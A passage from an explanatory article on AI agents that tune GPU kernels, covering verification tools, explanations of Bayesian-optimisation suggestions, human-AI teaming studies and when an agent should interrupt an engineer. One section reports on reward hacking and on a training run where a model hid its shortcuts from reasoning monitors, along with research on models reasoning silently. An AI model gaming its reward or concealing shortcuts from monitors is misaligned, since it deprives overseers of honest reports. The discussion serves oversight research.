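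CAKE's language is an *intermediate representation*, a form of the program between what a person would normally write and what the chip runs. It is *typed*, meaning that the compiler tracks the shape and number format of every piece of data. The agent declares each buffer and how many slices it holds, gives each group of threads a named role, and states which group waits for which. In a short example from the paper, one group loads 128×128 tiles into a three-slice buffer and another multiplies them. A barrier signals the second group when a tile is ready. The compiler works out the memory addresses and other mechanical details.

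With this information, the compiler can say much more than that a kernel crashed or was slow. Its findings name the buffer, role or stage involved, and they come in three strengths:

- *Gates* reject a kernel before compilation, for example because of unsafe synchronisation or an instruction that the chip doesn't support.
- *Reports* estimate the running time and name the likely type of bottleneck.
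- *Hints* suggest improvements that the agent may ignore.

Ye and colleagues tested CAKE on the main step of k-means, a method for sorting data into clusters. They gave the same model the same task in CAKE's language and in ordinary low-level GPU code, with three runs of each and a budget of 80 million tokens. With CAKE, the median best kernel was 1.144 times as fast as a tuned reference, compared with 0.928 times without it. The ranges overlapped (1.041 to 1.205 with CAKE and 0.852 to 1.151 without), so three runs of each can't establish the size of the advantage. The language and the diagnostics also changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the diagnostics contributed.

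CAKE comes closer than AVE to checking a reason about speed, because it estimates a kernel's bottleneck as well as its running time. But Ye and colleagues use these estimates to rank and filter candidates, and base the final decision on measurements from the chip. They have calibrated the timing model only for the B200 and H100, and it makes no predictions for other chips. The safety checks can also reject a good kernel or pass a bad one.

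In the FlashAttention-4 case, a declaration would probably have let an engineer see in the program that two operations shared the buffer. The engineer would still have needed a measurement to learn that the sharing hurt performance.

### Proving that the answer is right

In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) describe a system that tries to prove that a kernel gives the same answer as its PyTorch reference for every possible input of the declared shapes. Agents write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, so an agent's mistake makes the proof fail and can't lead to a false certificate.

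The process has four steps. First, a fixed translator turns the kernel into a mathematical model without using an agent. It rejects any kernel that contains an operation it doesn't support.

Next comes a proof that threads don't interfere with one another. Threads work in phases separated by barriers. Let W(u) be the memory locations that thread u writes in one phase, and R(u) the locations it reads. For any two different threads u and v, the proof has to show that

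W(u) ∩ W(v) = ∅ and W(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅,

so no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes in the same phase. The same rule applies to larger groups of threads.

An agent then reorganises the long list of instructions into loops and segments, and proves that this version behaves the same as the original. Finally, it proves that the segments together compute what the PyTorch program computes.

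Proofs can catch bugs that tests easily miss. Zhang and colleagues show a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines with one missing barrier. Without it, one thread may overwrite a slice of data while another is still reading it. On a particular GPU, the read may happen to finish first every time, so the kernel passes its tests. LARK finds two threads that use the same location and shows where the barrier belongs.

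GLM 5.3, one of the smaller models in the study, verified 10 of 12 basic kernels written in PTX, a low-level NVIDIA language. The successful proofs used an average of about 315 million input tokens. Opus 5.5 verified all five of the more complex kernels. Zhang and colleagues also made 42 faulty copies of verified kernels, each with one small change, and LARK rejected them all.

LARK verified nine of ten kernels taken from public libraries, after small adaptations. In the tenth, one thread reads a location while another writes to it. The program discards the value, so the bug is harmless, but LARK rejects every such conflict. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that a kernel gives wrong answers. Sometimes it means the agent ran out of budget before finishing the proof.

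The guarantee holds for exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results. In 16-bit floating point, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice still gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. LARK treats these two orders as equal. A new tile size often changes the order of a sum, so the engineer still needs tests with a numerical tolerance.

LARK also rejects kernels that use asynchronous copies, atomic operations (updates that other threads can't interrupt) or the bf16 number format, all of which are common in fast kernels. It would reject the FlashAttention-4 replacement, which uses asynchronous copies and bf16. Users still have to trust LARK's model of the GPU, Lean itself and the Lean version of the PyTorch program.

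These three systems cover different parts of a rationale:

| System | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AVE | The *choice*: the code pairs the right data, wherever there is an assertion | The limiting resource and the speed |
| CAKE | The *choice*: the buffers, roles and instructions fit together. It also estimates the *limiting resource* and the *predicted measurement* | Whether the estimates are right |
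| LARK | The *choice* and the *inputs*: the answer is right for every input of the declared shapes, apart from rounding | Rounding, the limiting resource and the speed |

Neither AVE's check nor LARK's proof shows that a tile size is fast. LARK could certify both a 16×16 tile and a 256×128 tile for the same multiplication even if one took ten times as long as the other, so the engineer would still have to time them.

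### Did the reason drive the choice?

An explanation can pass every test so far and still have played no part in the agent's decision. This is often visible in the log. If the agent timed twelve tile sizes, picked the fastest and then wrote its rationale, it based the choice on the measurements. That is an acceptable way to choose, but the rationale is then a hypothesis about why that size was fastest.

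When the agent gives its reason before measuring anything, the engineer can test that reason by changing a fact it relies on and asking again. In the 3072×3072 example, the small tile's advantage in arithmetic depends on the chip having 132 processors and disappears with 108. The engineer could start ten fresh sessions with each number and ask for a tile size without letting the agent time anything. Suppose it picks the small tile in nine of the ten sessions with 132 processors and three of the ten with 108. If the number made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. If it picks the small tile nine times in both cases, the calculation in its rationale probably didn't affect its choice.

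This matters most when the agent is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, as with the stored-answer trick. An engineer might hope to catch such tricks by reading the reasoning that an agent often writes out before it acts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes evidence that this can fail. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to see what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that the run's penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

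In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures showing that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased.

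In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning made these mentions less frequent. Even under that pressure, reading the reasoning revealed nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts.

A normal tuning run doesn't retrain the model, so the same thing may not happen when a harness rejects a rationale. The risk is more direct for a company that trains its own agent on past kernel runs. Such a company should leave the written reasoning out of the reward and look for shortcuts in the code. Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

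Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports an OpenAI study of two abilities that make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text before further training were also better at reasoning silently, as were models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. The study calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

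The trend may be uneven. Cheng points out that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

The rationale in a tuning log is further removed from the decision than the reasoning in these studies, because the agent writes it for a reader. The engineer can still test whether the stated cause is right, because the four-way comparison of tiles and buffers doesn't depend on who proposed the explanation. Changing the facts and asking the agent again gives better evidence of how it chooses than a longer explanation does.

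## Whether explanations help people judge a tuner's suggestions

The engineer can't run ten fresh sessions or time four combinations for every suggestion, so they usually read the agent's explanation and decide whether to test the idea. This works only if explanations help people tell good suggestions from bad ones. Researchers have tested whether they do many times, though mostly on tasks very different from GPU tuning.

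The experiments closest to kernel tuning use Bayesian optimisation, the search method that an expert's prior can steer. This method chooses by formula, so an explanation can break down the number that determined the choice. An agent's written rationale, by contrast, may have played no part in its choice.

### How the search picks the next trial

For any setting x, the search's statistical model predicts a value μ(x) and gives a standard deviation σ(x), which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The usual model, a *Gaussian process*, assumes that similar settings perform similarly, so its predictions are more certain near settings the search has already tried.

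A common rule is to try the setting with the highest value of

μ(x) + β·σ(x),

where β determines how much uncertainty counts in a setting's favour. Suppose the model predicts 500 trillion operations per second for a tile width of 128 with three buffers, with an uncertainty of 10. For a width of 256 with four buffers it predicts 470, with an uncertainty of 40. If β is 0.5, the scores are 505 and 490, and the search picks the narrow tile. If β is 2, they are 520 and 550, and the search tries the wide tile even though the model predicts that it will be slower.

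A tuner may suggest a setting because it should be fast (*exploitation*) or because little is known about it (*exploration*). An engineer who sees only "width 256, four buffers" can't tell which reason led to the suggestion. If the engineer knows that the setting is slow, a confident prediction that it will be fast means the tuner's model is wrong, whereas trying it for exploration may just waste a few seconds.

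The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes how an expert can take part in the search. The expert sees the highest-scoring candidates and either picks one or rejects them all and proposes another.

### Dividing the score among the parameters

*Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) presents ShapleyBO, which shows how much each parameter contributed to a suggestion's score. It divides the score among the parameters using *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members.

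The calculation starts from the model's average over the whole search space. It then fixes one parameter at its proposed value, sees how the average changes, and fixes the next. The order can affect the result, so the method averages over all orders. With two parameters, the tile width's share of any quantity v is

½ [v(width) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(buffers)],

where v(width) is the average with only the width fixed. Suppose the model gives these averages for the wide tile:

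| Fixed at the proposed value | Average predicted speed | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 | 20 |
| Tile width of 256 | 394 | 36 |
| Four buffers | 460 | 22 |
| Both | 470 | 40 |

The width's share of the predicted speed is ½(394 − 400) + ½(470 − 460) = 2, and its share of the uncertainty is ½(36 − 20) + ½(40 − 22) = 17. Because the score is a sum, the method can divide each part separately and add the shares afterwards. With β at 2, the uncertainty shares count double:

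| Parameter | From predicted speed (exploitation) | From uncertainty (exploration) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile width of 256 | 2 | 34 | 36 |
| Four buffers | 68 | 6 | 74 |
| Sum | 70 | 40 | 110 |

The total of 110 is the difference between this suggestion's score, 550, and the average score, 440. The table shows that the search proposed four buffers because the model predicts they will be fast, and a width of 256 mostly because the model has little data on wide tiles. An engineer who objects that wide tiles are usually slow would be disputing a prediction the model did not make.

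Rodemann and colleagues checked the method on functions where they knew the right answer. In one, the second parameter had twice as much weight in the result as the first, but the first caused most of the random noise. The search sought a low value while avoiding noise. On average, the second parameter contributed about 158 points to the predicted improvement and the first about 48. The first contributed 87 points to avoiding noise, and the second almost none.

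These numbers explain the model's score but contain no information about the chip. An engineer can't tell from a share of 68 for four buffers whether threads were waiting for data. An attribution supplies two of the six parts of a useful rationale, the choice and a prediction, but leaves out the limiting resource.

Experts may not want this much detail. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* shows its experts attributions from two methods, for the score, the prediction and the uncertainty. It argues that experts can then discard a candidate if the wrong parameters seem to matter. But *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports that experts consistently skipped the detailed breakdowns and looked for the recommendation. They also preferred "73% of max speed" to raw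 units. In response, the paper removes the raw Shapley values and puts a one-sentence recommendation first. For the wide tile, that sentence could be "Try a width of 256, mainly because we have tested few wide tiles", with the table underneath.

### A human-machine team without humans

Rodemann and colleagues also report that teams of a simulated human and a search algorithm did better with access to Shapley values.

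The task was to adjust an exosuit, a soft wearable device that supports the back, which had one setting for lifting and one for lowering. In an earlier study, 15 people had tried pairs of settings and said which they preferred. Rodemann and colleagues turned each person's answers into a model of that person's preferences, and the search had to find the settings the model rated highest. A second Bayesian optimiser simulated the human partner. It started with 90 data points as prior knowledge, while the main search started with three.

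The simulated human divided the lifting setting's Shapley share by the lowering setting's and compared the result with its own average ratio. If the two differed by less than a factor of two, it accepted the proposal. Otherwise it substituted its own choice. With an average ratio of 1.5, for example, it would accept any proposal with a ratio between 0.75 and 3.

Over 40 runs of ten trials each, this team beat the search alone and the simulated human alone for all 15 people. It also beat a team that intervened on every second trial, and one that applied the same kind of rule to the settings instead of their Shapley shares. The advantage was statistically significant for ten of the 15. So the attributions contained useful information that the settings alone did not, at least for a program that applied a fixed rule to them. This does not show whether a person could use them as well, and CISPA,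 a German research centre, names user studies as the next step in its article on the work.

When Rodemann and colleagues drastically reduced the simulated human's prior knowledge, every team did worse than the search alone. An explanation can show a kernel engineer where a suggestion conflicts with what they know, but rejecting the suggestion helps only if the engineer has information that the search lacks.

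### Rules for which settings to change

Attributions explain a single suggestion while the search is running. In *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*, Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025) present a method for people who receive the results afterwards, such as engineers who calibrate machines. The method, TNTRules (for "tune, no tune"), summarises what the model has learned as a list of if-then rules.

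The method draws many random settings from the search space and looks up the model's prediction and uncertainty for each, which takes no new trials. It then groups similar settings into clusters, merging them only if their predicted values vary by less than a chosen threshold. Each cluster becomes a rule. The "if" part gives the lowest and highest value of every parameter in the cluster, and the "then" part gives the predicted results, widened by two standard deviations in each direction. The method ranks the rules by measures such as how much of the search space they cover, and drops the weak ones.

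The full list for one neural-network tuning problem had 22 rules. A shorter version lists which parameters to adjust, within what ranges, and which to leave alone. For a kernel, it might read "tune the tile width between 64 and 128, and leave the number of buffers at three".

Because each rule gives a separate range for each parameter, it can cover combinations that don't work. Suppose a cluster contains 128×128 tiles with five buffers and 256×128 tiles with four, all with slices 64 numbers deep. Both fit in an H100's shared memory. The resulting rule, "height 128 to 256, four or five buffers", also covers 256×128 tiles with five buffers, which need 245,760 bytes when a block of threads can use only 232,448. Any errors in the model also carry over into the rules, and Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert assume the model is accurate enough.

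TNTRules scored better than three other methods on test functions and tuning problems, using measures such as how faithfully the rules matched the model. These measures do not assess whether a person makes better decisions with the rules.

### The egg experiment

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, tested this on 213 people, using a task that needs no expertise. Participants had to make a perfect soft-boiled egg on a simulated machine with six dials for settings such as the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. A formula turned the dial positions into a cooking time, and a time between 4 minutes 20 seconds and 4 minutes 45 seconds counted as perfect.

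The dials started at values recommended by Bayesian optimisation, some of which were wrong. Each person had five tries per egg and learned after each try whether the egg was undercooked or overcooked. Everyone first cooked three eggs with only the recommended values, then three more with an explanation from TNTRules. A third of the people saw the explanation as a bar chart, a third as rules and a third as a short text.

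| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 185 of 639 (29%) | 344 of 639 (54%) |
| "I understood the recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| "I understood how the machine works" (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 3.70 |
| Total on a trust questionnaire | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 64.8 | 58.6 |

People also needed fewer attempts, about 1.5 to 1.7 on average instead of 2.4. The three formats did not differ significantly in success, trust or perceived understanding. With 71 people per format, the study could have missed a small difference, but a large one is unlikely.

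The improvement from having an explanation is harder to interpret. Participants always cooked eggs without explanations before cooking eggs with them, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The researchers varied the eggs to prevent learning, but no group cooked all six without explanations, so they couldn't measure the effect of practice.

The explanations also contained much of the answer. For the ostrich egg, people were told to set the yolk-to-white ratio between 0.6 and 0.7, the egg temperature between 32 and 34 degrees and the yolk temperature between 61 and 62 degrees. The correct values were 0.7, 34 and 62. The suggested ranges cover about one three-thousandth of the combinations that the three dials allow, which makes them a very useful hint, but the explanation gave no reason for choosing them.

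Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues found no evidence that people relied too much on the explanations. But every explanation was truthful, so following one blindly carried little risk. The result may not apply to kernel engineers, who have to judge an agent that is sometimes wrong.

### When people can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it makes the answer easier to check. In its best example, an AI says that a maze has a path to the exit, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person can either trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws its path, the person can follow it in a few seconds and see whether it goes through a wall.

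Fok and Weld count a team of a person and an AI as successful only if it does better than either alone. They list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't let people check the AI's answer, usually because it only showed which facts had influenced the AI. The team failed in 21 of these. In the other three it succeeded, but it also succeeded when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five comparisons, people could check the answer, and the team succeeded every time. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld worked from published results and decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking.

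The maze example also shows why a rationale for a tile size should include alternatives. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest path, a path to one exit isn't enough, because the person would still have to find the other two. Fok and Weld predict that people would do better if the AI drew the shortest path to all three, though they didn't test this. Similarly, a profile of a 256×128 tile can show that it runs well, but an expert would need to compare it with 128×128 to know which is better.

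They also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI found its answer. If an agent timed a dozen tiles and wrote its reason afterwards, an engineer could still use the reason to check that choice, but not to predict the agent's next one.

### Who is better alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

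When people did better than the AI on their own, combining the two improved on the people's result by 0.46, but when the AI did better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. Another experiment used the same design and an equally accurate AI to identify birds, and people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

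Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. The analysis compared different experiments, which also varied in other ways, so this doesn't show that explanations are useless. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites another meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance. Both findings can be right, since an explanation may help people do better than they would alone but not help the team beat the AI.

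For kernels, this supports dividing the work by decision. An autotuner that has timed every tile size will usually choose better than an engineer, so an engineer who reads its explanation and overrides the choice will probably make the kernel slower. The engineer is more likely to improve a decision about workloads, because they know which customers are about to send longer files. In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to show whether dividing the work this way helps.

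### Finding the wrong step

A better layout might make checking easier. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 undergraduates worked solutions to school maths problems. Most of the solutions contained a planted error. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four layouts and had to decide whether each was correct and, if not, find the wrong step.

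| Layout | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

All three interactive layouts did significantly better than ordinary text. They were also slightly faster, but that difference could be chance.

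The first column of results is less impressive than it looks because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who always answered "incorrect" would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. Finding the wrong step is a better test because a student can't pass it by rejecting every solution. The diagram improved the result on that test by 19 percentage points.

Layout mattered here but not in the egg experiment, probably because the tasks were different. The egg explanations were two or three lines long, and people only had to follow them. The maths students had to trace four to seven steps and notice where one went wrong.

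A tiling rationale often contains the same kind of arithmetic. An agent could write a paragraph about why a 3072×3072 output suits small tiles, or it could give each step its own line:

- tiles down: 3072 ÷ 256 = 12
- tiles across: 3072 ÷ 128 = 24
- large tiles in total: 12 × 24 = 288
- processors, from the chip's data sheet: 132
- rounds: 288 ÷ 132 = 2.18, so 3

An engineer can check this in half a minute, and would notice quickly if the agent had used 108 processors by mistake.

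### Making people more cautious

Another approach is to encourage people to doubt the AI. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three ways of doing this on 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers chose roughly equal amounts of good and bad advice.

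One group saw the plain advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it, a third saw the model's less certain words highlighted in red, and a fourth had to work out the answer from advice that didn't state it. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice disagreed with their first answer.

| Advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
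| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both made people significantly better at rejecting bad advice. Both also seemed to make people reject more good advice, though that increase could be due to chance. Only the simple reminder improved the overall balance between rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice, and it didn't do so in the bean task. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

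Whether extra caution is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose an agent makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are good, and an engineer behaves like the people in this study. The engineer follows about 53 good suggestions and 11 bad ones with plain advice, and about 42 good and 8 bad with highlighting. Highlighting therefore helps the engineer avoid three or four bad suggestions but makes them miss 11 good ones. That is not worthwhile if the harness would have caught the bad suggestions in 90 seconds anyway, but it may be if they would have reached production.

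Across the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about the advice than after they made the right one, so it was a poor guide to whether they had chosen correctly.

### Trust, perceived understanding and correct decisions

An explanation can make people trust an AI more, make them feel that they understand it, or help them make better decisions. These effects don't always go together, and studies often measure only the first two.

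Truss and colleagues showed 128 people charts that explained an AI's decisions, with and without a text written by a language model. On five-point scales, the texts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 and perceived trust by 0.26. The ratings rose most among people with the least experience of such charts. The experiment didn't test whether participants really understood the charts, or whether the AI deserved the extra trust. A persuasive text could easily raise both ratings even when a tuner suggests a bad tile size.

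Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance on an AI by whether the AI was *likely* to do better than the person would, given what the person knew at the time. They object that judging it by how the suggestion turned out depends on luck. For example, an engineer might approve a kernel after 200 clean correctness trials and see it fail in production a week later. By their standard, that approval could still have been sound, but it would have been a bad decision if the engineer had approved the kernel because the rationale was well written, even if the kernel never failed.

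### Whether people learn from explanations

An explanation could also help later, if it teaches the engineer something that applies to the next kernel. Yu and colleagues hope developers will learn from what agents discover, but the evidence that they would learn by reading is weak.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to teach people how to choose the most informative test, a skill that is also useful in tuning. Participants looked for a faulty part in an electrical circuit using as few tests as possible. The best test splits the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, an even split gives 1 bit of information, while a split of one from seven gives about 0.54. After the training, people applied the same idea to blocked water pipes and to finding a number in an ordered list.

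Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned only from feedback on their answers, 62 also read explanations generated by language models, and 42 read short ones written by experts. The three groups did about equally well on all three kinds of problem.

Among people who had done well on their first problem, Ai and colleagues found that the expert-written explanations did help with the circuits, by about one standard deviation compared with feedback alone, while the generated explanations didn't. This comparison needs confirmation because the researchers hadn't planned it and examined several subgroups. They suspect that the generated explanations were too long for the task. Language models acting as judges had rated this kind of generated explanation above hand-crafted ones from earlier studies, so a high score from another model is poor evidence that an explanation will help people learn.

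The engineer can use a new case to test whether they understood the explanation. After reading why small tiles suit a 3072×3072 output, they could predict which tile will be faster at 2816×3072 before the agent times it. If they still expect the small tile to have an advantage in arithmetic, they have remembered the answer without understanding the reason for it.

### What carries over to tiling

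None of these experiments involved kernel engineers judging an agent's reasons for a tile size, so applying their results to kernels takes some guesswork. Engineers know far more about their task than most of the participants did, and they can usually check a suggestion by running the kernel, while someone judging a hotel review has no equivalent test.

That makes explanations less important for some decisions. An engineer can time two tiles on a known input in seconds, and so has little reason to read an argument about which is faster. A rationale is more useful when a quick measurement can't answer the question, such as whether the tile will suit next month's longer documents. It should then begin with the recommendation, show the closest alternative and include the command that runs the test that could refute the recommendation, so that checking it takes less time than working out the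 answer again.

Writing down an expected tile size before reading the agent's takes only a few seconds and may also help. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people who saw an explanation before answering became anchored to the AI's answer. Bo and colleagues had everyone answer alone first, so their results can't show how much this helps.

A team can measure how well its reviewers read rationales by planting errors, as Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues did, but in only a minority of cases. It could take 20 old rationales that proved correct and change one fact in each of five, for example by replacing 132 processors with 108 and recalculating the rounds. If a reviewer flags four of the five and only one of the other 15, reading is a useful filter. If the reviewer approves all 20, the approval step adds delay without catching errors, and the time would be better used running the refuting tests.

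## Stepping in while the agent is running

An explanation is most useful before the agent has spent a night on an idea. By the time the engineer reads the morning summary, the agent may have made 200 attempts in a direction the engineer would have ruled out in a minute. MaxKernel's interactive mode avoids this by stopping after every phase, while Chen and colleagues told their agent never to ask questions. Most teams will want something in between, so they need a rule for when the agent should interrupt the engineer with a question.

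### Horvitz's threshold

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out such a rule for LookOut, the program that offered to open a user's calendar. LookOut reads an email and estimates the probability p that the user wants the calendar. It then either opens the calendar or waits, and the user either wants it or doesn't. Each of the four outcomes has a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. For example:

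| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| LookOut waits | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The expected utility of opening it is

p·u(open, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(open, unwanted),

and the expected utility of waiting is

p·u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(wait, unwanted).

Let B be the benefit of opening a wanted calendar, u(open, wanted) − u(wait, wanted), and let C be the harm of opening an unwanted one, u(wait, unwanted) − u(open, unwanted). The two expected utilities are equal when pB = (1 − p)C, so the threshold is

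p* = C ÷ (B + C).

In the example B is 0.6 and C is 0.4, so LookOut should open the calendar if p is above 40%.

The threshold depends on what the user is doing. An unwanted window is worse for someone concentrating on another task. If the window's utility falls from 0.5 to 0, C rises to 0.9 and the threshold to 60%. Someone in a hurry loses more when LookOut fails to help, which raises B and lowers the threshold.

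LookOut can also ask the user whether to open the calendar. Asking is less annoying than opening an unwanted window, but slower than opening a calendar the user wants. If asking has a utility of 0.9 when the user wants the calendar and 0.8 otherwise, the same calculation gives two thresholds. LookOut should wait if p is below 17%, ask if p is between 17% and 75%, and open the calendar without asking if p is above 75%.

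Horvitz found that people wanted more time with long emails before they accepted help, so LookOut waits longer to offer help when an email is long.

### What a question costs

A tuning agent can use the same rule to decide whether to ask the engineer about its next direction. Let q be the chance that the direction is wrong, d the chance that the engineer notices, T the time saved if so, and c the cost of asking. If the direction is wrong, asking gains dT − c on average. If it is right, asking loses c. With these in place of B and C, the threshold is

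q* = c ÷ ((dT − c) + c) = c ÷ (dT),

so the agent should ask when q × d × T is greater than c.

Suppose asking the engineer takes 15 minutes, the engineer notices 80% of bad directions, and catching one saves 240 minutes. Asking then saves an average of 192 minutes when the direction is bad, so the agent should ask if the chance of a bad direction is above 15 ÷ 192, or about 8%. An agent that is 90% sure of its direction should therefore still ask.

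That is a surprisingly low threshold, and it depends on three assumptions:

- *A minute of the agent's time is worth a minute of the engineer's.* If the engineer's time is worth four times as much, the question costs 60 minutes and the threshold rises to 31%.
- *The engineer never objects to a good direction.* If they do so 10% of the time, and each mistake wastes 240 minutes, a question about a good direction costs 15 + 24 = 39 minutes on average. The threshold is then 39 ÷ (177 + 39), or 18%.
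- *The engineer answers straight away.* If the agent asks at midnight and stops until nine, the question costs nine hours of searching. That is more than it could save on average even if the direction were certainly wrong. The agent should write the question down and work on something else until the morning.

The rule also needs an accurate value of q. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a wrong direction at 5%, but such directions are actually wrong 20% of the time. It doesn't ask, although a 15-minute question would save 38 minutes on average, so it loses about 23 minutes each time it stays silent. An agent that estimates 20% when the true figure is 5% does ask, and spends 15 minutes to save about 10. In this example, overconfidence wastes more than four times as much time as excessive doubt.

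If the agent's error is consistent, the engineer can correct for it by moving the threshold. When the true chance is always four times what the agent states, the agent should ask whenever it states more than about 2%. When the true chance is a quarter of what it states, it should ask above 31%.

The expert can use the log to decide which correction to make. If the agent gave each of 20 directions a 5% chance of being wrong and four or more were wrong, the rating is probably too low, because an accurate rating would produce that many failures less than 2% of the time. But if the agent gives every direction the same 5% rating, no threshold will separate good directions from bad ones.

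Agents may judge their own progress poorly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave each agent a research question, six days and $3,000 in model credits, and asked for a paper worthy of a leading AI conference. The agents solved the engineering problems but couldn't tell when a solution was good enough. This is easier for a kernel agent because it can time its kernels, but timings don't show whether a better design exists. It is therefore safer to combine the agent's own doubts with signs of trouble that software can detect in the log.

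### Three ways a search gets stuck

Intellifusion's agents had a procedure for getting unstuck. After several failures in one direction, a coding agent consulted a research agent that searched the web. If there was still no progress within the time allowed, the coding agent reported back and waited for the planning agent to choose another strategy. Even so, Luo and colleagues saw three kinds of stall that people had to resolve.

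The agents kept making small tweaks after progress had stopped, and might not propose a more drastic change until someone pushed them to. The team's own sparse attention kernel shows how small tweaks can stop helping. Each thread uses about 192 registers, so a processor can hold only about 10% of the threads it supports, and the kernel spends much of its time waiting. Luo and colleagues think further gains probably require a redesign. An engineer who sees a profile like this could ask the agent to halve the number of registers rather than run another sweep of tile sizes.

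The agents also reverted good changes when a test failed because of an unrelated bug. This mistake can last because the log then lists the change as a failure and later rounds avoid it. The engineer can search the log for promising ideas that failed a correctness test and have the agent apply each one alone to the last version that passed. If the kernel still passes, the bug was somewhere else.

Finally, the agents searched too little for references and sometimes missed an example they needed to write a stronger kernel. This is the easiest stall to fix, because an engineer who knows the field can quickly name the right library.

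The team's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and newer models may need less help. Fable 5.1 found the blocked buffer in its FlashAttention-4 replacement on its own, though only after trying small variations for 1.4 hours. An engineer who stepped in after an hour might have credited the intervention with a recovery that the agent was about to make anyway.

### Baidu's plateau check

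*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* describes how Baidu's team built human intervention into the tuning loop. A supervisor step checks for stalling, cycles, regressions, plateaus and diminishing returns, and passes a list of blocked and recommended directions to the next round. If it finds a plateau, meaning that new candidates have stopped improving on the best one, a person steers the search.

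The team steered in four ways:

- switching between GPT and Claude models;
- asking other agents to review or debate the work;
- supplying reference kernels or documentation;
- changing the programming language, for example from Triton to CUDA C++ when the kernel needed direct control of memory.

All of these change what the agents work with, but none bypasses the tests. A bad suggestion from the engineer wastes some rounds but can't cause a slow kernel to be accepted as the new best version. Switching models and asking for a review require no knowledge of kernels, so the harness could try both automatically and call the engineer only if they fail.

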